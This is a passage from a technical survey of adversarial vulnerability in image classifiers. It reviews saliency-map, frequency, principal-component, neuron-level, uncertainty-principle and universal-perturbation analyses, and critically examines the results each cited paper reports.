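The same baseline applies to distances. If the slopes stay constant over the distance, the nearest class change within a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as far away as the nearest one overall. For seven directions among 784, that is 10.6 times as far. Seven named features are interesting only if the class changes at a much shorter distance than that.

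The chosen features often form a complete set of perpendicular directions, as pixels do. Their shares of the squared gradient then add up to 1, so pixels, spatial frequencies and random directions are equally sensitive on average. These sets differ only in how unevenly the sensitivity is spread among their features.

A researcher who picks features after looking at the gradient needs a stricter control. If the 784 entries of a gradient were independent Gaussian noise, the vector of the seven largest in absolute value would still be about 28% as long as the full gradient.

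### Single pixels

An early attack used the Jacobian to decide which pixels to change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted the network to return a particular wrong class t. For each pixel i, let $a_i$ be the slope of the score for t, and let $b_i$ be the sum of the slopes for all the other classes. Their adversarial saliency map gives the pixel the value

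$$S_i=\begin{cases}a_i\,|b_i| & \text{if } a_i\ge 0 \text{ and } b_i\le 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Brightening a pixel with a high value raises the score for t and lowers the combined score of the other classes. Few pixels do both alone, so the attack searches for pairs. In one example, the first pixel has a slope of 5 for t and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while the second has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, giving the pair a value of about 26.6.

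Pairing $a_i$ with $b_i$ only makes sense for raw scores, because the slopes of the softmax probabilities add up to zero at every pixel. With softmax probabilities, $b_i=-a_i$, so the map reduces to $a_i^2$ wherever $a_i$ is positive.

At each step, the attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness and recomputes the slopes. It stops once the network returns class t or the attack has made all the permitted changes. Against LeNet, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.10% of the time and altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each image took less than a second.

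These perturbations are sparse but not small. Turning 32 black pixels white produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 5.7. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25, the generous limit that Goodfellow and colleagues used, produces one of length 7.0. The attack also selects pixels separately for each image, so the 4.02% is not a fixed set of pixels on which the network depends.

Some of the chosen pixels would also matter to a person. When Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a blank image, the pixels it brightened for classes 0, 2, 3 and 5 formed recognisable digits.

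### Spatial frequencies

A spatial frequency is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes with a particular spacing and orientation. The lower the frequency, the wider the stripes. Every image is a sum of these patterns, so they form a complete set of features, just as pixels do.

Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used them to draw a map of a network's sensitivity. For each frequency they take a stripe pattern $U_{ij}$ of length 1 and add it to every test image,

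$$x'=x+r\,v\,U_{ij}$$

where v fixes the size and r is a random sign for each colour channel. The network's error rate on the altered images becomes the colour of one cell in a grid, with the low frequencies at the centre. The result is a Fourier heat map. A 32 × 32 image has 514 distinct frequencies, so one map over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 5 million forward passes. It needs no gradients, so masked gradients can't distort it.

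Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. Fog changes an image mainly at low frequencies, so this added sensitivity probably explains why the three adversarially trained networks tested by Croce and colleagues did much worse on foggy images than the ordinary one.

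Maiya and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies in adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, and differ clearly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet. They argued against the view that adversarial examples are a high-frequency phenomenon.

A heat map also records a typical response to a frequency rather than the worst one. Stripes can shift sideways and differ between the three colour channels, so most frequencies correspond to six dimensions of image space, and each test samples one direction among them. A single backward pass gives the slopes along all of these directions, because the Fourier transform rotates image space and can be applied to the gradient. But those slopes describe tiny changes, while a heat map uses changes of size v. Measuring margins along each frequency avoids having to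 choose v, and some experiments track these margins while altering the training data.

### Principal components of the data

Principal components, unlike pixels and frequencies, depend on the training images. They are the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. For photographs, the leading components are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and the trailing ones are fine detail.

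Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, summarise earlier findings. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that adversarial images have unusually large variance along some components. Jere and colleagues found characteristic changes in the components across several architectures. When Bhagoji and colleagues removed the low-variance components before classification, attackers needed considerably larger perturbations.

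The removal result should be compared with the random baseline, because removing directions would make attacks somewhat harder even if adversarial perturbations were not concentrated in low-variance components. Suppose a defender keeps 100 of 784 directions. A gradient unrelated to the principal components would lose 64% of its length, and an attacker would need a perturbation 2.8 times as long if the logit gap stayed the same.

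Steunou and colleagues compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, each of which uses only a few pixels. If a linear classifier with weights u follows a projection W, its weights on the original pixels are $W^\top u$. As with any linear classifier, an image with margin m is safe from changes smaller than $m/\|W^\top u\|_1$ in ℓ∞ or $m/\|W^\top u\|_2$ in ℓ2. They argue that sparsity shrinks both norms and so increases both safe distances.

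For ℓ∞, the argument is correct about the norm. A component of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 28 when spread evenly over 784 pixels and 7 when spread evenly over 49. With the same margin, the guaranteed ℓ∞ distance is four times as large in the 49-pixel case.

This fails for ℓ2 because ordinary and sparse components both have length 1. Ordinary components are also perpendicular, so the largest singular value of W is exactly 1. Sparse components of length 1 need not be perpendicular, so for them the largest singular value of W is at least 1, and the general ℓ2 bound is never better than the one for ordinary components.

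Steunou and colleagues tested both versions on handwritten digits and on telling aeroplanes from frogs, with a small nonlinear network after the projection. The sparse version still lost accuracy more slowly under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 result must have some cause other than a smaller norm, perhaps larger margins.

### Units in the last hidden layer

A learned feature can also serve as the thing to move. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ask how far the output of one unit in the last hidden layer must change before two classes tie. Each logit is a weighted sum of these outputs, so the answer is exact. If y is the predicted class, j a rival and $W_{ik}$ the weight from unit i to class k, the required change is

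$$\Delta_i=\frac{f_y-f_j}{W_{ij}-W_{iy}}$$

Suppose the logit gap is 6, and the unit's weights are 0.5 for the predicted class and −0.25 for the rival. Then Δ = 6/(−0.75) = −8, so the unit's output must fall by 8 to produce a tie. If the unit ends in a ReLU and its output is now 3, it can fall by at most 3, so no image can produce the tie through this unit alone.

Δ is also a flawed measure of sensitivity because it depends on how a unit's output is scaled. Dividing the output by 10 and multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by 10 makes Δ ten times smaller without changing the classifier. Δ also describes only the final layer, so the output of a unit with a small Δ may still be hard to change by altering the image.

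Suri and Evans therefore also searched for images. They calculated what the network would output if one unit shifted by Δ, then looked for a permitted perturbation that produced the same output. In the table, "top 4" means four separate attacks, one on each of the four most sensitive units, counted as a success if any of them works. The ℓ∞ limits are the usual ones for each dataset.

| Network | PGD | Top unit | Top 4 | Top 16 |
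|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sensitivity penalty | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |

Aiming at one unit is very effective on ImageNet, but the attack does not hold the other units fixed, because the search tries to match the network's whole output. Choosing a unit mainly determines which near-tie the attack aims for. Some units hardly vary across the dataset, so no image is likely to shift them by Δ, yet attacks aimed at them still succeeded. The table is better evidence that many targets lead to adversarial examples than that changing one unit makes the attack succeed.

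The third row comes from a network that Suri and Evans trained with a penalty on sensitive units. They describe it as slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the adversarially trained network, which is true under PGD. But their own 16-unit attack fooled it 66.9% of the time, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples. Perturbations made on an ordinary network also often fooled it, which is another common sign of masked gradients.

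Removing the sensitive units doesn't improve robustness. When Suri and Evans removed the most sensitive 20% of units, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, reached a similar result using a different measure, the average change in a unit's output when PGD alters the image. When they scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on unaltered images had collapsed by the time those outputs reached 70% of their normal size. Scaling down the same number of other units had little effect. Output size alone could explain part of this difference, because units with large outputs will tend to change more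 under attack, and scaling them down removes more of the signal.

They also found that attacks aimed at different classes disturbed mostly the same units in the early layers but different units in the late ones. A list of sensitive late-layer units therefore depends on which wrong class the attacker targets.

### Two kinds of classifier head

The formula for Δ assumes a fully connected head, the usual final layer that computes weighted sums. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compares this head with an ℓ2 head, which stores one reference point per class and picks the class whose point is nearest to the learned features z.

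Wang measures how much a feature change ε alters each score relative to its original size. For a fully connected head with weights w, the relative change is

$$S_c=\frac{\|\epsilon\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where γ is the angle between ε and w, and θ the angle between z and w. For an ℓ2 head it is at most $\|\epsilon\|/\|z-w\|$. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features made an average angle of 66.81° with the weights of their own class and 90.01° with those of other classes. At nearly 90° the cosine is close to zero, which makes $S_c$ enormous.

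But a change of class depends on the gap between the leading logit and the others, not on the relative change in any one of them. If another class's logit rises from 0.01 to 0.5, it has grown fiftyfold but is still far below a leading logit of 10.

The two heads are also more alike than the comparison implies. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\|z-w_k\|^2=2\,z\cdot w_k-\|w_k\|^2-\|z\|^2$$

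The last term is the same for every class, so the nearest reference point is the one with the largest $z\cdot w_k-\tfrac12\|w_k\|^2$. This is a fully connected head with the bias for class $k$ set to $-\tfrac12\|w_k\|^2$. For fixed features, any advantage of an ℓ2 head must therefore come from the positions of its reference points. After full training, an advantage could also come from different features or weaker gradients.

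The experiments are consistent with this interpretation. A plain ℓ2 head raised one CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under a single gradient attack by 4.6 percentage points, but failed on ImageNet. Wang's preferred design mixes stored reference points with others computed from the current batch of images. It raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% on the strongest CIFAR-10 network, and from 58.3% to 60.6% on an ImageNet network. The ImageNet figure fell to 55.1% when the distance rule was kept but the other components were removed or simplified.

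Wang acknowledges that the batch-based design obscures gradients and tests it with attacks computed on two substitute networks and with an attack that needs no gradients. These gains are therefore more credible than gains measured with PGD would be.

### An uncertainty relation for features

In quantum mechanics, the square of a particle's wave function, ψ², gives the probability density of its position. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the spreads of the particle's position and momentum can't both be arbitrarily small. *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities* (Zhang and Meng, 2024) applies the same mathematics to a classifier's loss.

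They fix a label y and divide the loss by a constant so that its square integrates to one over all images:

$$\psi_y(x)=\frac{L(x,y)}{\sqrt{\beta}},\qquad \beta=\int L(x,y)^2\,dx$$

Each feature $x_i$ then has a spread $\Delta x_i$, its standard deviation when ψ² serves as the probability density. It also has a gradient spread, $\Delta p_i=\sqrt{\int(\partial\psi_y/\partial x_i)^2dx}$. The relation is

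$$\Delta x_i\,\Delta p_i\ge\tfrac12$$

Zhang and Meng interpret a small Δx as precise recognition and a large Δp as vulnerability to gradient attacks. Under this interpretation, an accurate network must be vulnerable to these attacks.

The integrals run over every pixel value at once, which makes them impractical to compute. Zhang and Meng instead hold every feature but one at its average value, estimate a one-dimensional integral by Monte Carlo sampling, and repeat this for randomly chosen features. They still describe the process as "exceedingly time-consuming", and it limited them to three small networks, the largest with eight convolutional layers. Because the average of many digits is a grey blur, this method also measures the loss around an image unlike any the network normally sees.

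Zhang and Meng also report that attacking features, the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the classifier, works better than attacking pixels and gives a clearer trade-off between Δx and Δp. They split each trained network in two, retrained the classifier from random weights, and perturbed its inputs directly.

The comparison doesn't show that learned features are more vulnerable than pixels. A limit of 8/255 is a small part of a pixel's range, but a learned feature can have any range, so the same limit may allow a much larger relative change. An attacker who can set the features directly also has more power than one who can only change the image, since there may be no image that produces the altered features.

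### Does the inequality say anything about neural networks?

The proof takes two steps in one dimension. Let a be the mean of x under ψ². Since $\psi\psi'$ is half the derivative of ψ², integration by parts gives

$$\int (x-a)\,\psi\,\psi'\,dx=-\tfrac12$$

as long as ψ falls to zero at both ends. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the left-hand side is at most $\Delta x\,\Delta p$, and the relation follows. Nothing in this involves layers, weights, training or classes. It is equally true of the height of a hill, once suitably normalised.

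A bell curve $\psi\propto e^{-x^2/4s^2}$ has Δx = s and Δp = 1/(2s), so it meets the bound exactly for every s. It shows the trade-off without involving any image data.

The inequality also depends on the loss vanishing at the ends of the range. Pixel values stop at 0 and 1, and a classifier's loss need not vanish there. For example, a loss that is constant over the whole range has a Δx of 0.289 and a Δp of zero, so their product is zero and the inequality fails. The full derivation in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the squared loss has a finite integral, if necessary after discarding very large losses, and that assumption isn't enough on a bounded range.

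Even where the inequality holds, Δx is hard to relate to accuracy. The loss for the label "8" is small on images that the network recognises as an 8 and large elsewhere. ψ² therefore puts most of its weight on images outside the class, so its spread does not measure the width of the region that the network labels "8".

Training results offer a further check. The 2022 paper reports accuracy after one epoch and after 50, both on unaltered images and under PGD:

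| Dataset and network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 97.31% → 98.72% | 41.44% → 53.74% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 98.65% → 99.57% | 90.88% → 98.27% |
| MNIST, YGCNN | 97.35% → 99.19% | 59.84% → 45.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 45.71% → 63.07% | 12.49% → 2.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.42% → 86.86% | 10.67% → 1.45% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 67.71% → 86.61% | 10.64% → 0.08% |

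Four networks became more accurate but less robust, and two improved in both accuracy and robustness. The inequality allows both outcomes because it only sets a lower bound on a product and doesn't determine how far above that bound a network will be. There may well be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the inequality doesn't explain it.

### The 2026 probe

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* replaces the expensive integrals with a quantity that takes one backward pass per image. It starts from a stronger inequality. For a direction u, write $x_u$ for the image's position along u and $p_u$ for the slope of the loss in that direction. The new wave function has the old ψ as its magnitude and the loss as its complex phase, and the relation becomes

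$$(\Delta x_u)^2(\Delta p_u)^2\ge\tfrac14+\mathrm{Cov}(x_u,p_u)^2$$

where the covariance gives more weight to images with a high loss.

This version is no more specific to networks than the original. With the complex phase, $(\Delta p_u)^2$ is the sum of the old gradient spread squared and the ordinary variance of $p_u$. The first term times $(\Delta x_u)^2$ is at least ¼, by the original inequality. The second term times $(\Delta x_u)^2$ is at least the squared covariance, because no correlation exceeds 1 in magnitude. Adding these two bounds gives the new relation.

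The covariance motivates the probe, which is the absolute cosine of the angle between an image and its loss gradient:

$$c(x)=\frac{|x\cdot p|}{\|x\|_2\,\|p\|_2}$$

Zhang and colleagues say that this probe is a stand-in for the correlation in the inequality, not an estimate of it. Multiplying every pixel value by 1 + t changes the loss at the rate $x\cdot p$, so the probe measures the share of the gradient's length that lies along one chosen feature, the image's contrast. Under the random baseline, an unrelated gradient would score about 0.014 on CIFAR-10. The score depends on which pixel value counts as zero, but not on the gradient's magnitude.

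As training progressed, the average score fell towards zero for correctly classified images and stayed higher for misclassified ones. This held for convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The probe could therefore plausibly identify difficult images, but computing the gradient requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can already check which images the network misclassifies.

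The paper then uses the idea in a training method called ConjMask, which finds images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about and substitutes random values for the pixels that contribute most to the cosine. LogitReg penalizes widely spread logits. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and can use either the usual loss or one based on a ratio of logit differences.

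| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | APGD, usual loss | APGD, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |

Under PGD, ConjMask looks better than the best network on the public leaderboard, but changing the attacker's loss reduces its accuracy to 1.28%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that different losses probe different channels of sensitivity, and say that the method does not obfuscate gradients. Masked gradients are the simpler explanation of this drop. A robust network has to withstand every attack within the limit, so networks should be compared by the lowest figure in each row. By that measure, ConjMask with LogitReg reaches at most 36.92%, below TRADES at 42.27%, though it is far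 more accurate on unaltered images and trains in about a third of the time.

### What a chosen basis can hide

Testing features one at a time misses sensitivity to their combinations. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the logit gap on a CIFAR-10 image is 6, and changing any one of the 3,072 pixel values can narrow the gap at a rate of 0.1 per unit. Flipping the class with one pixel value would take a change of 60, so the classifier would appear insensitive if each value were tested separately. Yet moving every value by 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255, in the direction that narrows the gap is enough to close it.

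The choice of basis also affects whether a few features seem to dominate. For example, if the gradient of a classifier for 32 × 32 grey images were a single stripe pattern, its sensitivity would have an effective dimension of 1 when measured along frequencies, but about 683 out of 1,024 when measured along pixels. Both figures would be correct, but only the frequency measurement would help a researcher find the stripes.

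## Measurements pooled over many images

Every image has its own Jacobian, so a few sensitive directions per image could add up to thousands across a dataset, or they could be nearly the same for every image. If images share these directions, an attacker could compute one perturbation in advance and use it on images they have never seen. Johnson and Rim computed a new set of seven directions for each image when they removed them from attacks on handwritten digits, so their result doesn't show whether the directions are shared. Testing this requires gradients or perturbations from many images and a measure of how much they overlap.

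### The gradient covariance

The standard measure starts with the gradient of one output, such as the gap between two logits, at each of n images. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves a unit vector $\eta_i$ that records only its direction. The gradient covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\eta_i^\top$$

For any unit direction u, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the average squared cosine of the angle between u and the gradients. The top eigenvector maximizes this average. The eigenvalues sum to 1, so the sum of the k largest, $s_k$, is the average share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the best k-dimensional subspace. If gradients pointed in random directions, $s_k$ would approach k/d as the number of images grew.

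Suppose three images have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The average of their outer products has eigenvalues 0.76, 0.24 and 0, so one direction accounts for 76% of the average squared gradient. The effective dimension is 1/(0.76² + 0.24²), or about 1.57.

For normalised gradients, the effective dimension is also 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs of gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. An effective dimension of 100 means that two gradients typically have a cosine of about 0.1, positive or negative. Because the average includes the self-pairs, a small sample makes the sharing look stronger than it is. With 64 images, the effective dimension can't exceed 64, even if every gradient is perpendicular to all the others. It is safer to compute the directions on one set of images and measure the captured share on another.

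For full-size ImageNet images, the matrix would take up about 90 gigabytes, so researchers usually stack the gradients as rows and compute the singular vectors of that smaller table. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses an unnormalised version of the matrix, the average gradient outer product, to show which pixels affect a classifier's output. It keeps only the diagonal, which takes up about 600 kilobytes. The diagonal contains the average squared gradient for each pixel value, but it can't be used to find a shared direction that combines many pixels.

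Replacing $\eta_i$ with $-\eta_i$ also leaves the covariance unchanged. A large top eigenvalue therefore shows that images share an axis, but moving them all the same way along it could bring half of them closer to the boundary and push the other half away.

### Active subspaces

Engineers who study complicated simulations have long used the same matrix to find the few combinations of inputs that affect the result. They call the span of its leading eigenvectors the active subspace. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to classifiers, using the loss as the output and leaving the gradients unnormalised. The average squared slope of the loss within the span of the top r eigenvectors then equals the sum of the r largest eigenvalues.

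Leaving out the normalisation gives some images far more weight than others. In a two-class network with the same Jacobian everywhere, an image whose correct class is assigned probability 0.5 counts 2,500 times as much as one whose correct class is assigned 0.99. The active subspace of the loss therefore mainly describes images on which the network is unsure or wrong.

An active subspace also differs from the principal components of the data. If images vary mostly in overall brightness and the classifier ignores brightness, the first principal component is brightness, and the active subspace excludes it.

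Cui and colleagues first studied four intermediate layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The layers have between 8,192 and 16,384 units, but they counted only 105, 84, 54 and 36 active directions. Their 95% threshold is looser than it appears because it applies to the root of the summed squares, which corresponds to about 90% of the squared gradient, and because they count only the singular values they computed.

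The spectrum fell more slowly in ResNet-110, a deeper network whose layers each add a correction to their input. Cui and colleagues suggest that this addition makes the layer's Jacobian less likely to have low rank. But a universal perturbation computed for ResNet-110 fooled it on 92.8% of images, compared with 80.0% for VGG-19. The number of active directions in a hidden layer therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how often a single perturbation added to the images will fool the network.

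To build that perturbation, they compute the top eigenvector, step along it with whichever sign fools more images, and repeat the calculation on the images not yet fooled. The table gives fooling rates on test images for perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 10. The middle column shows results for the original method for universal perturbations, stopped after ten passes. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothes, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

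| Dataset | Active subspace | Original method | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

The last column shows that these perturbations are large. On CIFAR-100, a random vector of the same length changes more than half of the predictions, so the 83.5% is less impressive than the 74.9% on CIFAR-10. Images of one class also have more in common than images in general. A perturbation computed only for trousers fooled the Fashion-MNIST network on 98.0% of trouser images.

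### One perturbation for many images

The original method, from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. Whenever the classifier still gives x + v the same label as the image x, the method uses DeepFool to find a short extra step that changes the label, adds that step to v, and trims v back to the size limit. It makes several passes through the set, until v changes the labels of enough images.

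The perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 steps out of 255, fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures. That limit is two and a half times the usual one for ImageNet. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of new pictures. Perturbations also transferred between networks, and the one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of pictures.

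Reshuffling the images produced a different perturbation each time, and five of them for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1, so a single direction could not explain all of these results. Random vectors in a k-dimensional subspace have typical cosines of about $1/\sqrt k$, so these perturbations look more like samples from a shared subspace of a hundred dimensions or more. Retraining also suggests that there are many such directions. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%.

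"Universal adversarial perturbations" also reports that these perturbations push most images into a few "dominant labels", although the method does not require this. The paper suggests that these labels may occupy large regions of image space.

A year later Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed far fewer images. They stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer for a batch of images and looked for the perturbation ε that most disturbs that layer across the batch:

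$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ \sum_j\|J(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q\quad\text{with}\quad\|\varepsilon\|_p=L$$

With p = q = 2, the solution is the top eigenvector of $\sum_jJ(x_j)^\top J(x_j)$. This matrix is the gradient covariance with all the units of a layer in place of one output. They used q = 10 and set p = ∞ to match the ℓ∞ limit. They solved the problem with a generalised form of power iteration because the full matrix for 64 images would have taken up about 30 terabytes.

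Using 64 images and the same limit of 10 steps, they fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test pictures, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images, they fooled VGG-19 on 56%. They estimate that the original method needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%, although it reaches 77.8% with 10,000.

The calculation uses no labels and doesn't search for a class boundary. Its perturbations work by disrupting early layers, and they resemble repeated edges. This probably explains why the VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 more often than VGG-16's own did (60% against 52%). A layer's singular value is a poor predictor of its fooling rate. In VGG-19, the layer with a value of 785 gave a fooling rate of 60%, and a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52%. Layers differ in output scale, so their singular values aren't directly comparable.

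*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) pooled finished perturbations instead of Jacobians. It placed one perturbation per MNIST test image in a matrix, and the matrix's singular values fell quickly. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network 36% of the time on average. For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly and the rate was 1.7%. Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary further from the images, so the drop in the fooling rate doesn't measure how much less the images share sensitive directions.

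Many researchers infer from such results that the normal vectors of boundaries near different images lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, as *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* describes in a summary of earlier work. The normal at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary and is the gradient of the logit gap there.

### When a sideways step reaches the boundary

*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) offers a different geometric explanation, based on how the boundary bends. Suppose an image is at distance r from a flat boundary. If it moves parallel to the boundary, it never gets there. If the boundary bends towards the image like part of a circle of radius R, the same sideways move reaches it after a distance of

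$$t=\sqrt{2Rr-r^2}$$

When R is 50 times r, t is about ten times r. Moving in the opposite direction works equally well. If the boundary bends this way along the same direction at most images, a single long enough perturbation along that direction will fool the network on most of them. The 2017 paper found such shared directions in networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also found that universal perturbations computed by the original method lie along directions in which the boundary is strongly curved, although that method doesn't consider curvature.

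### Curvature and class: the study by Jetley, Lord and Torr

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what the network uses these directions for. Their method handles one target class at a time. For "frog", they use DeepFool to move every image that the network labels as something else to the boundary with "frog". At that point they compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the frog logit minus the logit of the image's original class. They then average the Hessians over all the images and compute the eigenvectors of the average. The boundary bends towards the other classes along eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues, bends away from them along those with large negative eigenvalues, and is flat along those with eigenvalues near zero.

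They acknowledge that they use the word "curvature" loosely. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its exact second derivatives are zero or undefined. They estimate the Hessian from gradients at nearby points, which measures how a smoothed boundary bends. They also skip the projection onto the boundary's surface. The published algorithm doesn't divide by the length of the gradient, as a true curvature calculation would, so images with steep logits count for more.

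They then moved images along these directions and plotted the class scores. Along a positively curved direction for "frog", the frog logit rose whether the image moved forward or backward, until it exceeded the other logits. The network classified a deer image with faint diamond-shaped stripes added as a frog. Moving frog images along negatively curved directions made the network stop classifying them as frogs, while moving images along flat directions had no effect over a wide range. The directions look like simple textures with no visible connection to the class.

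The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The frog logit is therefore roughly G(a) + H(b), where a is the image's component along the direction and b is everything else in the image. One perturbation can work on so many images because the direction's contribution to the logit hardly depends on the rest of the image. Since each direction is associated with a class, this also explains the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found.

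Jetley and colleagues suggest that the scores are symmetrical because contrast is often irrelevant in nature. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. Handwritten digits always have the same contrast, so networks trained on them needn't show the symmetry. Symmetry makes the sign problem of the gradient covariance less serious, because a large enough move in either direction raises the score for two images on either side of the low point, even though their slopes have opposite signs.

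### Accuracy and vulnerability along the same directions

Next they tested how much classification depends on these directions. They kept d directions per class, projected every image onto the subspace spanned by those directions, and measured the unchanged network's accuracy on the projected images. For several networks, a fairly small number of strongly curved directions brought accuracy close to its usual level, whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions were much less useful. Accuracy on training and test images rose together along the most curved directions, so the network's reliance on them isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

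Subspaces that preserved more accuracy also contained a larger share of the length of adversarial perturbations from DeepFool, the gradient-sign method and the universal method. To rule out that the attacks were merely biased towards these directions, Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to a given subspace. It needed only short perturbations in subspaces where a person could still recognise the projected images, but long ones elsewhere.

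They obtained similar accuracy curves with less computation by stacking DeepFool perturbations from many images and ordering their singular vectors by singular value. DeepFool perturbations concentrate in the leading directions, as expected, because those directions were computed from the same perturbations. The accuracy result is informative because the construction does not require attack directions to be useful for classifying unaltered images. But natural images also have most of their length in a few directions, and a subspace that keeps more of the image should help both the classifier and the attacker. A comparison with the same number of principal components of the images would help show whether this explains the accuracy result.

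They conclude that suppressing the response to these directions must reduce accuracy. To test this, they removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet pictures by shrinking and re-enlarging them before AlexNet classified them. They used DeepFool perturbations made for the original network, at their original length and at 2, 5 and 10 times that length.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate, ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
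|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

At the original perturbation length, shrinking the pictures to 200 pixels seems to remove two-thirds of the vulnerability while lowering accuracy by two points. Most of that protection disappears when the perturbation's length doubles. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so almost any later change to the picture can move it back across. Even ten times the original length is under 3% of the length of a typical image. An attacker who knew about the resizing could do better still. Jetley and colleagues report that DeepFool was as effective as before when confined to the directions that remain after resizing.

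These results show that deleting directions from the input of a trained network lowers accuracy and gives little real protection. They don't show that every robust network must be less accurate. Suppose two classes lie at −10 and +10 along one direction, with the boundary at zero. Deleting that direction would reduce the classifier to guessing, but an attacker would need a perturbation of length 10 to reach the boundary. A network can therefore depend on a direction without being easy to fool along it, and training can change how easily it is fooled without changing how much it depends on that direction.

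Adversarially trained networks give some evidence that this happens. The best CIFAR-10 network on the public leaderboard is far more robust than the ordinary network listed there and only about one point less accurate on unaltered images. The two differ in more than their training method, so the comparison can't show exactly how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, but it makes a large unavoidable loss less likely. Jetley and colleagues also allow that such a loss may be avoidable, since they expect a real solution to come from networks that use the features in a more complicated way.

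### From shared gradients to a fooling rate

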